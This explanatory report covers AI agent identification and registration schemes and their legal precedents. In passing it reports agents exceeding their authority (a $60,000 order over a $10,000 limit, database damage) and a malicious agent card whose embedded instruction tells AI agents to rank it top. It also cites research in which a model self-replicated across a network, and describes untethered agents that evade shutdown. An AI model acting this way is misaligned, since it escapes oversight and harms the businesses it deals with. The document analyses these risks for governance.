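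2. Presentation: The agent sends the record with each order and signs the order with its secret key.
3. Verification: The supplier's system checks the builder's signature on the record and the agent's signature on the order. It asks the builder whether the identifier is still valid, then decides whether to deal with an agent that has these attributes.
4. Revocation: After the agent damages the database, the supplier reports the identifier to the builder. The builder stops that copy, marks the identifier as withdrawn and records the incident. Other suppliers that check the identifier can then refuse it.

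The builder's signature prevents an outsider from inventing a record or altering a genuine one, while the agent's signature prevents anyone from using a copy of a genuine record for a different agent. Neither signature shows that the attributes are true, so the supplier still has to trust the builder.

This identifier would not have stopped the $60,000 order, because the spending limit belongs in a delegation token or payment mandate. It would be more useful in the dispute over the database, because the supplier would know from the start that the shop was behind the agent and could ask the builder for the logs of one particular copy.

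### From the model to the person responsible

An identifier can refer to several different things, and each is useful for a different purpose.

| What it refers to | What it is useful for | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Warning everyone who uses a faulty release | Thousands of unrelated agents may use the same model. |
| The product, such as version 4.2 of the purchasing agent | Recalls and safety certificates | Every customer has the same version, and an update can make a certificate out of date. |
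| The deployment, meaning the agent as one shop has set it up | Permissions and a lasting record of behaviour | The shop may run several copies, and an attacker may have hijacked only one. |
| The running copy | Finding out which copy damaged the database | The copy may exist for only a few seconds. |
| The responsible person | Knowing whom to sue | The name does not show which copy to stop, and the person may have no money. |

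*How to Count AIs* uses "thin" identity to mean the link between an AI's action and a human, and "thick" identity to mean the separation of one AI agent from another. A victim who wants compensation mostly needs thin identity. Thick identity matters if the law is to penalise AI agents themselves, because a penalty has to fall on the agent whose goals it is meant to frustrate.

The paper illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change what Betty does. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. Two copies of one model could be like either pair of twins, and giving each copy its own identifier does not settle which.

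Software also changes in ways that aircraft do not. Chan and colleagues suggest the following rules:

- A saved copy keeps its identifier when a user reloads it, because its history still affects its behaviour.
- If a user splits one session into two, each branch gets a new identifier that links to the original.
- If a user merges two copies, the result gets a new identifier that links to both.
- If someone trains a system further, the new version gets its own system identifier, with a link to the old one.

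A helper agent's ID would also link back to the agent that created it. Suppose a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts helpers at several AI companies. If the phone service requires an ID from each helper, investigators can follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

These links are easy to break. A user can paste the text of an old session into a new one and get much the same behaviour with a clean record. Attributes also go out of date. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, which describes the system and its risks.

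If an agent copies itself to another computer along with its secret key, two agents have the same identifier. Without the key, the new copy has no identifier. Blycha and colleagues cite research published by Anthropic in October 2026, which suggests that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

The number of identifiers could also become unmanageable. If the purchasing agent starts 20 helpers for each order and the shop places 50 orders a day, the builder would have to issue more than 1,000 identifiers a day for one customer. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) warns that identities for short-lived copies could add needless complexity and raise privacy concerns. Tying identity to a device does not work, because several agents can share one device and one agent can use several.

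The paper instead proposes separating the lasting agent from its running copies. The shop's deployment could have one stable identifier, with temporary ones under it for copies and helpers. A supplier would normally check only the stable identifier, and would check the temporary ones after an accident. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also proposes recording who authorised the agent, which tools it can use, and the scope and duration of its permission.

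### Designs in use and in draft

None of the main designs does all of this. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no technical standard covered delegation to an AI agent from beginning to end.

The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, is an open standard that lets AI agents from different companies find and instruct each other. A company can publish an agent card, a file at a fixed location on its website that gives an agent's name, description, skills and address. Version 1.0 of the protocol requires eight pieces of information on the card, but the name of the organisation behind the agent and a digital signature are optional. Because the card describes a service, a shop could learn from it what a supplier's sales agent offers, but not which copy of that agent the shop dealt with.

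Public use of these cards looks very limited. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a check of 36.1 million internet domains that found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000. The true number is probably higher, because companies can also share cards through directories or set up connections with partners directly.

Signed web requests have more support from large technology companies. An automated visitor publishes its public keys at a web address, then signs each request and includes that address. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the details. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google.

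Their document is a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It builds on a 2024 IETF specification for signing web messages. The group planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, but the document was still a working draft in September.

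According to the web-crawling company Crawlbase (2026), Cloudflare began accepting signed requests in its programme for verified bots in July 2025, without waiting for approval, and on the same day made blocking AI crawlers its default setting. Meunier and Major give no figures for how many automated visitors sign their requests, but note that most web requests carry no signature.

In this design the web address is the identifier. A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to do anything. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish more information about an agent, including its purpose and expected request rate.

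If the keys are at a standard location on a website, the identifier is in effect a domain name, and the domain's owner vouches for the keys. This is convenient because domain names are cheap, and a supplier that already knows the builder's website can recognise its agents without a new registry. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) objects that domain names expire and can pass to a new owner. That owner could then benefit from the reputation of the agents that used the domain before.

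Drake would give each agent a permanent string of 20 consonants, so that no identifier spells a word people would pay to own. Competing registrars would enrol agents in a single worldwide registry. There are five levels of assurance, and at the top two each identity needs its own physical security chip or token, which makes it expensive to create thousands of identities. But an agent on rented cloud servers would usually qualify only for a lower level without that protection, and many of the agents that are hardest to tell apart run on such servers.

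The October 2026 version is a single-author draft that no IETF working group has adopted. Drake's own organisation, 1id.com, runs a beta version, but Drake deliberately left deployment figures out of the draft.

The central record in Drake's design also leaves out the operator's contact details, so the supplier could recognise the purchasing agent years later and still not know whom to sue, unless the registrar had collected those details and was willing to disclose them. *TessIndex* (2026), a research proposal, would link each agent to an accountable owner, with one record in a central database and another on a blockchain. That link would be more useful to the supplier than a permanent identifier, if someone had checked who the owner was.

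### Forged, borrowed and misleading identifiers

Stealing a key is usually easier than forging a signature. A thief with the purchasing agent's key could place orders that seem to come from the shop. Meunier and Major's design has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can remove the stolen key from its published list, but websites may keep accepting it until they refresh their copies. Signatures that expire within a minute or so limit the reuse of a captured request, but a thief with the key can keep signing new requests.

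A security chip makes the key much harder to copy. But as Drake acknowledges, malicious software on the same computer may still make the chip sign something. A log that contains the shop's identifier is therefore good evidence against the shop, but not proof. Chan and colleagues worry that investigators could falsely accuse people who lack the expertise to challenge the system, and say that IDs should not be the only evidence.

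Owners might also lend their identifiers, much as an adult might buy alcohol for a minor. The borrower's misconduct would damage the owner's reputation, which should discourage lending, but only if a new identifier with a clean record is hard to get. With signed web requests, an operator can abandon one web address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

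A genuine identifier can also come with misleading attributes. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found 310 agent cards, of which reviewers judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included the instruction that it "should be the top recommendation". A signature on that card would have shown where it came from, but an AI agent choosing between services might still have followed the instruction.

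Software can screen the cards, with mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the harmless cards. The shop would be safer if its agent treated cards as advertising and relied on facts that someone other than the seller had checked.

### Privacy and control over identifiers

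A permanent identifier could let websites track a consumer's agent across the internet, as they already track people with cookies. The agent's searches and purchases might reveal an illness or a political opinion. Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details of an agent's activities can identify its user even if the user's name is left out. Advertisers could also try to influence particular agents, and governments could demand to know who was using them.

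Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or role instead of an individual. A website could then see that an agent came from a particular shopping service, but not which customer the agent was working for. The service could keep a record of the customer and disclose it under a court order, although its records would be an obvious target for hackers. Giving the agent a different identifier on every website would protect privacy better, but website operators could no longer warn each other about a particular agent.

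How much an identifier should reveal depends on what the agent does. There is little reason for an agent that compares headphones to identify the consumer it works for. An agent that can change a supplier's database is more dangerous, and a business that uses one has a weaker claim to anonymity.

An issuer that can withdraw identifiers can shut a company's agents out of the market. Under Drake's rules, nobody can delete or reassign an identifier. If a court forced a registrar to close, its customers could move to another one. But no authority could withdraw a dangerous agent's identifier either, so each website would have to decide whether to refuse the agent.

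Signed web requests need no central issuer, since anyone with a website can publish keys, but the companies that check the signatures have power over who gets access. Crawlbase, which has a commercial interest in easy access for crawlers, describes access to the web as splitting into a signed lane and an unsigned lane. Its concern is still reasonable. Cloudflare helps write the protocol, checks signatures for many websites and runs its own programme for verified visitors. A small developer with a valid signature could still be refused access.

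### Agents without an identifier

People who use AI agents for fraud will not willingly identify them. Meunier and Major note that a visitor without a signature might just be a person with an ordinary browser, so a missing signature does not reveal an agent either. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) study how to recognise web agents from the technical traces they leave. Such methods may help a website spot an agent, but the traces do not show who is legally responsible for it.

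Identifiers will do little unless services check them and refuse or restrict agents without them. If a supplier treats identified and unidentified agents the same way, a shop loses nothing by leaving its agent unidentified. Secure web connections (HTTPS) spread without a central authority enforcing their use, partly because browsers began to warn people about sites without them. Chan and colleagues hope that similar pressure will work for AI agents.

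Chan and colleagues do not want every service to turn unidentified agents away. A website could limit how many requests these agents may send, and keep strict requirements for large payments or contact with people. People who run agents on their own computers would also need an easy way to get an ID, or they would have to use a large provider. They suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that automatically issues security certificates to websites.

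Sellers may accept typical orders from unidentified agents but require an identifier for very large ones. Suppose a seller earns 20 dollars on a typical order from an unidentified agent and loses an average of 5 dollars per order to fraud and disputes. Refusing these orders would cost it 15 dollars each, so it will keep accepting them. On a very large order, it might earn 2,000 dollars but expect to lose 3,000, which gives it a good reason to insist on an identifier.

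That calculation covers only the seller's own losses. A phone company can earn money from scam calls while the people who answer them bear the losses, so it may keep connecting unidentified agents unless the law requires it to stop.

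## Should AI agents have to be registered?

Compulsory registration could give businesses a reason to refuse unidentified agents even when other people would bear the harm. It would legally require agents to have an identifier linked to a named person, and would penalise people who run an unregistered agent or, in some proposals, do business with one.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes registration as a requirement that a person, company or product be known to a government agency before it can legally take part in the economy. Companies are the closest model. An American company must give the state an address and the name of someone who accepts legal papers for it, so a customer with a claim can sue without first tracking down the shareholders. Hadfield wants people who deal with AI agents to be able to consult a similar record.

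The supplier in the purchasing example could use a register to find out that the shop runs the agent, but would still need a legal ground for making the shop pay, because registration does not determine who is liable.

### What transport registers require

In the United States, with few exceptions, owners must register their aircraft before anyone may fly them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives each aircraft a number, which the owner must display on the outside, and the registration lasts seven years. An owner who knowingly flies an unregistered private aircraft can go to prison for up to three years. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot have valid registrations in two countries at once. The rules are fairly easy to enforce because aircraft are large, display their numbers and have to land.

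A ship registers with a country, called its flag state. Larger ships also have a seven-digit number that stays with the hull when the name, owner or flag changes. A treaty on oil pollution requires a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil to have insurance, and lets victims sue the insurer directly. Officials can check the insurance certificate when the ship enters port. Owners can weaken this system by choosing a lenient flag state. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping by tonnage, although most of the owners are based elsewhere.

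Drones are a closer comparison, because they are cheap and many private individuals own them. FAA registration costs $5 and lasts three years. A hobbyist with a drone that weighs more than 250 grams must register, but one registration covers all the hobbyist's drones, while a business must register each one. Most registered drones must also have Remote ID, which broadcasts the drone's identity, its position, and the location of its controls or take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the signal, but only the authorities can look up the owner's name. Owners who ignore these rules are hard to catch, so the rules rely partly on manufacturers, who must build Remote ID into new models. A home-built drone without Remote ID may fly only in FAA-approved areas.

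US trucking rules do the most to make sure victims get paid. A company that carries other people's goods across state lines must register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration and show its number on its trucks. If it uses heavier trucks, it needs at least $750,000 of liability insurance for ordinary freight and $5 million for the most dangerous cargoes. The insurer files proof of coverage with the agency and must give 30 days' notice before cancelling. The insurer must also pay an injured person in some cases that the policy would not otherwise cover, and can then recover the money from the trucking company. Inspectors can take an unregistered company's trucks off the road.

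Some trucking companies escape a bad record by closing and registering again under a new name. The US Government Accountability Office found 1,136 new applicants in 2010 that showed signs of this. An AI agent's owner could do the same in seconds, so a register of agents would have to track owners at least as carefully as agents.

All of these systems depend on somebody checking registration at an airport, a port or the roadside. An AI agent doesn't pass through any of these places, but it does need computing power, money and access to other people's systems. The companies that supply these things would have to check its registration.

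### Rajagopalan's six layers

Rajagopalan combines these precedents with the rules for driverless cars into a scheme of six layers, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution. For the purchasing agent, the layers might work like this:

- Registration: The shop files its name and address before the agent places any orders.
- Identification: The agent sends its registration number with each order.
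- Verification: The seller's system checks that the number is genuine and current.
- Financial responsibility: The shop proves that it has insurance or assets to pay for damage up to a set amount.
- Lifecycle traceability: The record shows when the shop changes the agent's model, transfers the agent to someone else or shuts it down.
- Suspension: After the agent damages the database, a regulator suspends the registration, and sellers stop accepting its orders.

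The supplier needs the financial layer as much as the name, because the shop could register the agent through a company that owns $100. Suspension has a recent precedent in California, which suspended the permits for Cruise's driverless cars in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. But a suspended AI agent would be harder to spot than a driverless car on a public street, and it could keep running unless the businesses it deals with check the register.

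Rajagopalan wants the layers to put a human back at the end of the chain. Hoel and Aguirre similarly recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems. A register that followed their recommendation would have to name a human being, not just a company.

### Hadfield's registers

Hadfield has proposed separate registers for AI models and AI agents. The model register, first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, would cover only the most advanced models. The initial threshold was just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run, and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test. The register could help a regulator spot a dangerous model, but the supplier could not use it to find out which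 customer was running the agent that damaged its database.

The agent register would link each agent to a person or company responsible for it. Hadfield thinks registration would be even more necessary if agents became legal persons that could be sued directly, because a court would have to know which assets and debts belonged to which agent.

Hadfield would enforce both registers by requiring businesses that buy access to a model to check that its developer had registered it, and anyone transacting with an agent to check the agent's registration. Similarly, American employers can face penalties if they hire someone without checking that the person may work in the country. Revoking an agent's registration would work as an off-switch, since law-abiding businesses would stop dealing with the agent.

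A modest penalty could change a seller's behaviour. The seller in the previous section gained an average of $15 from each typical order by an unidentified agent. If accepting such an order carried a 5 percent chance of being discovered and fined $500, the expected fine would be $25, so the seller would do better to refuse.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a milder scheme from an August workshop. An agent would register with a private registry and receive a pseudonymous identifier that works like a licence plate. The registry could trace it to the principal, but the other party to a transaction would not normally see the principal's name. That party could ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask for more information, such as what the agent is authorised to do. A neutral third party could hold sensitive details and release them through legal proceedings if the agent caused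 harm.

This scheme needs no new law or government body, so it could start sooner. But as Hadfield's own paper explains, its main weakness is that a private scheme can govern only its members and the parties to a transaction. If an agent breaks into the computers of a company it has never done business with, nobody at that company will have had a chance to ask for an identifier, and the agent may not have one. Hadfield concludes that protecting outsiders requires a public register.

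### Registration as a benefit

Deployers might also register voluntarily if they got something in return. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, would offer them limited liability, which courts could set aside if they abused it. Blycha and colleagues describe Werbach's three tiers of registration. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records its function, its deployer, the data it may use and how autonomous it is, and brings legal protection. Full registration adds a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay if the registered party does not.

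Limited liability would also attract businesses that expect to cause more harm than they can pay for, so it would be safer to require a large enough bond at every tier that offers it.

Avishka Wickramaratna's proposal, which Blycha and colleagues also discuss, would record an agent's spending limits, its power to delegate and the date its permission expires. A seller that had to check such a record would have notice of the shop's $10,000 limit. Ledger, which published the proposal, sells the kind of hardware signing device that users would use to authorise their agents' first permissions.

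### The Multi-Agent Systems Report

The most elaborate proposal responds to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian government report from August 2026. The report examines what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations deal with each other. Blycha and colleagues call it the Multi-Agent Systems Report.

Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent have a lasting identifier linked to an accountable principal, a named owner who oversees the agent's setup and actions. An organisation can arrange this for its own agents, and a group of organisations can agree to it by contract. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue identifiers to every agent. An AI company can issue them to agents on its own platform, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer, and other participants cannot force them to carry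 an identifier.

The report illustrates the problem with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind them, or one for every 88 agents. A principal with 88 agents can have them recommend one another as if they were independent customers. If each agent's identifier led back to its principal, a reputation system could count all 88 recommendations as one.

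Reid and colleagues do not say whether governments should make registration compulsory. They describe the gaps that companies cannot close alone and leave the remedy to legal scholars and regulators.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues take up that question with the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026. It would register every AI agent that takes part in "consequential activity", preferably at the moment of its creation, because a later entry cannot show who authorised what the agent had already done. For the purchasing agent, it would work roughly like this:

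1. The shop registers the agent as a legal object, and the entry names the shop as the legal person responsible for it.
2. The shop signs contracts in a form that software can apply. They set out the agent's authority, including the limit of $10,000 per order.
3. The agent receives a credential based on those contracts. If it creates a helper, the helper gets its own entry and a credential that is no broader.
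4. Before an important action, software at the shop and the seller checks it against the contracts. The software can allow the action, refuse it, forward it or refer it to a person.
5. If the agent breaks the rules, the shop or another party with the power to do so revokes its credential. All the credentials derived from it become invalid too.

The $60,000 order should fail at step 4. Security software that checks only where an agent connects might have let it through, because the agent was ordering from an approved seller.

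An agent's authority can also expire. A military drone's instructions could fix the area and duration of its mission, so that its authority would end on time even if it had lost contact with its commanders. Reid and colleagues note that existing decentralised systems rely on credentials that expire quickly, which work poorly for long-running agents because someone has to keep reissuing the credentials.

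AULA would require much more than a register, because all participants would need compatible software and contracts that the software can apply correctly. Vaguer duties are harder to write in that form than a limit of $10,000. Blycha and colleagues cite an estimate that such infrastructure could bring Australia $18.22 billion in economic benefits in its fifth year, but they accept that nobody has yet measured the economic effect of registration.

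A government could run the register itself or accredit an independent one. Either register would for now depend on Nooriam, the company that developed the underlying protocols, to specify them and certify software that uses them. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could take over from Nooriam later, and a government would be wise to insist on this before making the system compulsory.

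| Proposal | On the register | Who registers | Threshold | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's model register | AI models | The developer | Initially, models larger than GPT-4 | Penalties for commercial buyers that do not check, and suspension of the model |
| Hadfield's agent register | AI agents | The user or developer, depending on who is liable | Agents that act in markets with a high degree of autonomy | A duty on others to check, and revocation |
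| Hadfield and colleagues | AI agents, under pseudonyms | The agent, through a link to its principal | None, but riskier actions call for more checks | No legal penalty, but others may refuse to deal |
| Werbach | AI agents, in three tiers | The deployer | Higher tiers for greater risks | Loss of legal protection |
| AULA | AI agents and the data they use | The responsible legal person | "Consequential activity" | Refusal by participating systems |

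### Short-lived agents and home computers

Registering every running copy of an agent would create the same problem as giving each one an identifier, because there would be too many copies. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years. The simplest solution is to let one registration cover all the copies a deployer runs, as one registration covers all of a hobbyist's drones. The deployer would keep its own log of the copies and produce it after an accident.

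Registering an A-corp would have a similar effect, because the agents inside it would not need to be registered separately. *How to Count AIs* proposes that the owners would have to disclose their names when they formed the company, and that a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

AULA's separate entries for helpers would provide better evidence but would be much more burdensome. Reid and colleagues suggest lighter precautions against helpers that keep running after their parent agent has stopped. The parent can shut down its helpers when it stops, and each helper can have a time limit.

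People can run AI agents at home on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Requiring all of these agents to be registered would be nearly impossible to enforce and would mostly affect agents that sort family photographs or summarise email. The law could instead require registration only when an agent does something that could seriously harm third parties. Hadfield and colleagues name opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials as activities that might need more than an identifier. In each case, the business providing the service can check that the agent is registered, wherever the agent runs.

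### The cost to small users

Registering an agent need not cost much, since registering a drone costs $5, but insurance might. A trucking company can pass the premium for $750,000 of cover on to its customers, but a student who uses an agent to compare laptop prices has no customers to charge. A sensible threshold for these requirements would depend on what the agent can do, not on the size of its owner, since even a one-person firm can give an agent access to a hospital's records.

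Suppose the law exempted agents that could spend no more than $10,000 a month and could not change other people's data. The shop could avoid registration by having its bank enforce the spending limit and asking the supplier for an account that can only place orders. Small users would have a cheap way to comply, and unregistered agents would be less dangerous. The limit would have to apply to all of an owner's agents together. Otherwise, the shop could split its spending among ten agents to stay under it.

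### Surveillance and the power to suspend

A register of agents could end up recording what people do with them. Blycha and colleagues propose a central register that would not show names or the contents of transactions, and the parties would keep the detailed records. The pseudonymous scheme also hides the principal's name from most people who deal with the agent. But Hadfield suggests that a model's customers might have to verify its registration every time their software sends it a request. If the registry logged those checks, its records would show how often each business used the model and when.

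A duty to refuse unregistered agents would also affect people who do not use agents, because a website cannot refuse an agent that looks like a person without checking whether its visitors are human. Hadfield and colleagues warn about this burden. It is a good reason to limit the duty to large or dangerous transactions and exempt ordinary browsing.

A government could also misuse the off-switch, for example to suspend an agent that a newspaper uses to search public records. The law should therefore let the agent's owner appeal quickly to a court, and allow suspension without notice only when waiting would be dangerous.

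### Foreign agents

A country cannot easily punish a foreign developer that fails to register, but it can penalise domestic businesses that buy from it. Hadfield's proposed duty on buyers would therefore, in practice, require foreign developers to register before selling in that country.

Countries might recognise each other's registers, as they do for aircraft and ships, but developers could then choose the most lenient one. A country could reduce this problem by accepting foreign registrations only if they named a responsible person and came with insurance that local victims could claim on. The insurance is important because a foreign company named on a register can still ignore a court's order to pay.

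### Criminals, ownerless agents and the power to refuse

Criminals have no more reason to register an agent than to identify it, and some agents may have no owner to register them. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can practically trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts agents that run in so many places that nobody can easily switch them off.

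According to Hyperdimensional, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not copy their models elsewhere or try to obtain replacement computers. But in Anthropic's October research, which Blycha and colleagues cite, an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers on a small network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the break-in step trivial.

Blycha and colleagues accept that no register can stop an agent from breaking into a computer. But they argue that such an agent will usually still need something from businesses, such as a bank account, a rented server or goods from a shop, and that these businesses can refuse to deal with it. The more businesses refuse unregistered agents, the fewer resources those agents can obtain. Blycha and colleagues therefore want registration to start before unregistered agents become common.

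Some of the necessary software already exists. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, which more than 100 organisations are working with, uses a supervisor program to control each agent's connections. Blycha and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require operators in sensitive industries to set the supervisor to block any agent without a valid registration.

Refusal works best at banks and hosting companies, which have continuing relationships with their customers and can ask who they are. It works less well at ordinary websites, which may not recognise an agent, and it doesn't stop an agent from using a server it has hijacked. Agents can also get around it by using cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues worry that strict payment rules could push agents to do this, and suggest that developers train agents not to use cryptocurrencies without a human's explicit instruction. That would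 help with agents on commercial platforms, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to behave differently.

Registration would still help against some criminals. If running an unregistered powerful agent were an offence, the police could act before they could prove fraud, though someone would first have to find the agent. Similarly, inspectors can stop an unregistered truck before it crashes.

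### Registration laws and bills in 2026

No law in force appears to specifically require the registration of AI agents. Hadfield found no registration scheme specifically for AI in the United States. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) found only one governance framework anywhere dedicated to AI agents, which Singapore published in January 2026. According to *AI Identity*, Singapore's cybersecurity agency had already advised organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, but such a registry is for an organisation's own use.

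The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to register themselves and the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. Providers that don't register can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover (for large companies, whichever is higher). The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems to as late as December 2027. Blycha and colleagues think most AI agents probably fall outside these high-risk categories. The shop's purchasing agent would almost certainly fall outside them too.

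China requires companies to register certain algorithms and chatbots. For example, the provider of a recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion must file its details with the internet regulator within ten working days of launching the service. The filing identifies the company that provides a service, but not the customer who uses it to run an agent.

American states have not gone even that far for AI agents. Delaware's draft bill would put artificial intelligence companies on a public register, but only if their founders chose that legal form, and the shop could run its purchasing agent without forming such a company. Argentina's government bill also deals with registering companies. Senator Warner's federal bill relies on technical standards and users' documented permission.

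Vietnam may be coming closest to a register of AI agents. A draft law presented to its National Assembly in October 2026 would extend electronic identity to software and make each identity traceable to an owner or lawful manager. Blycha and colleagues point out that the draft would not let another business check whether an agent was acting within its principal's authority. For example, a supplier could find out that a shop owned the agent placing an order, but could not see a $10,000 limit on the agent's authority.
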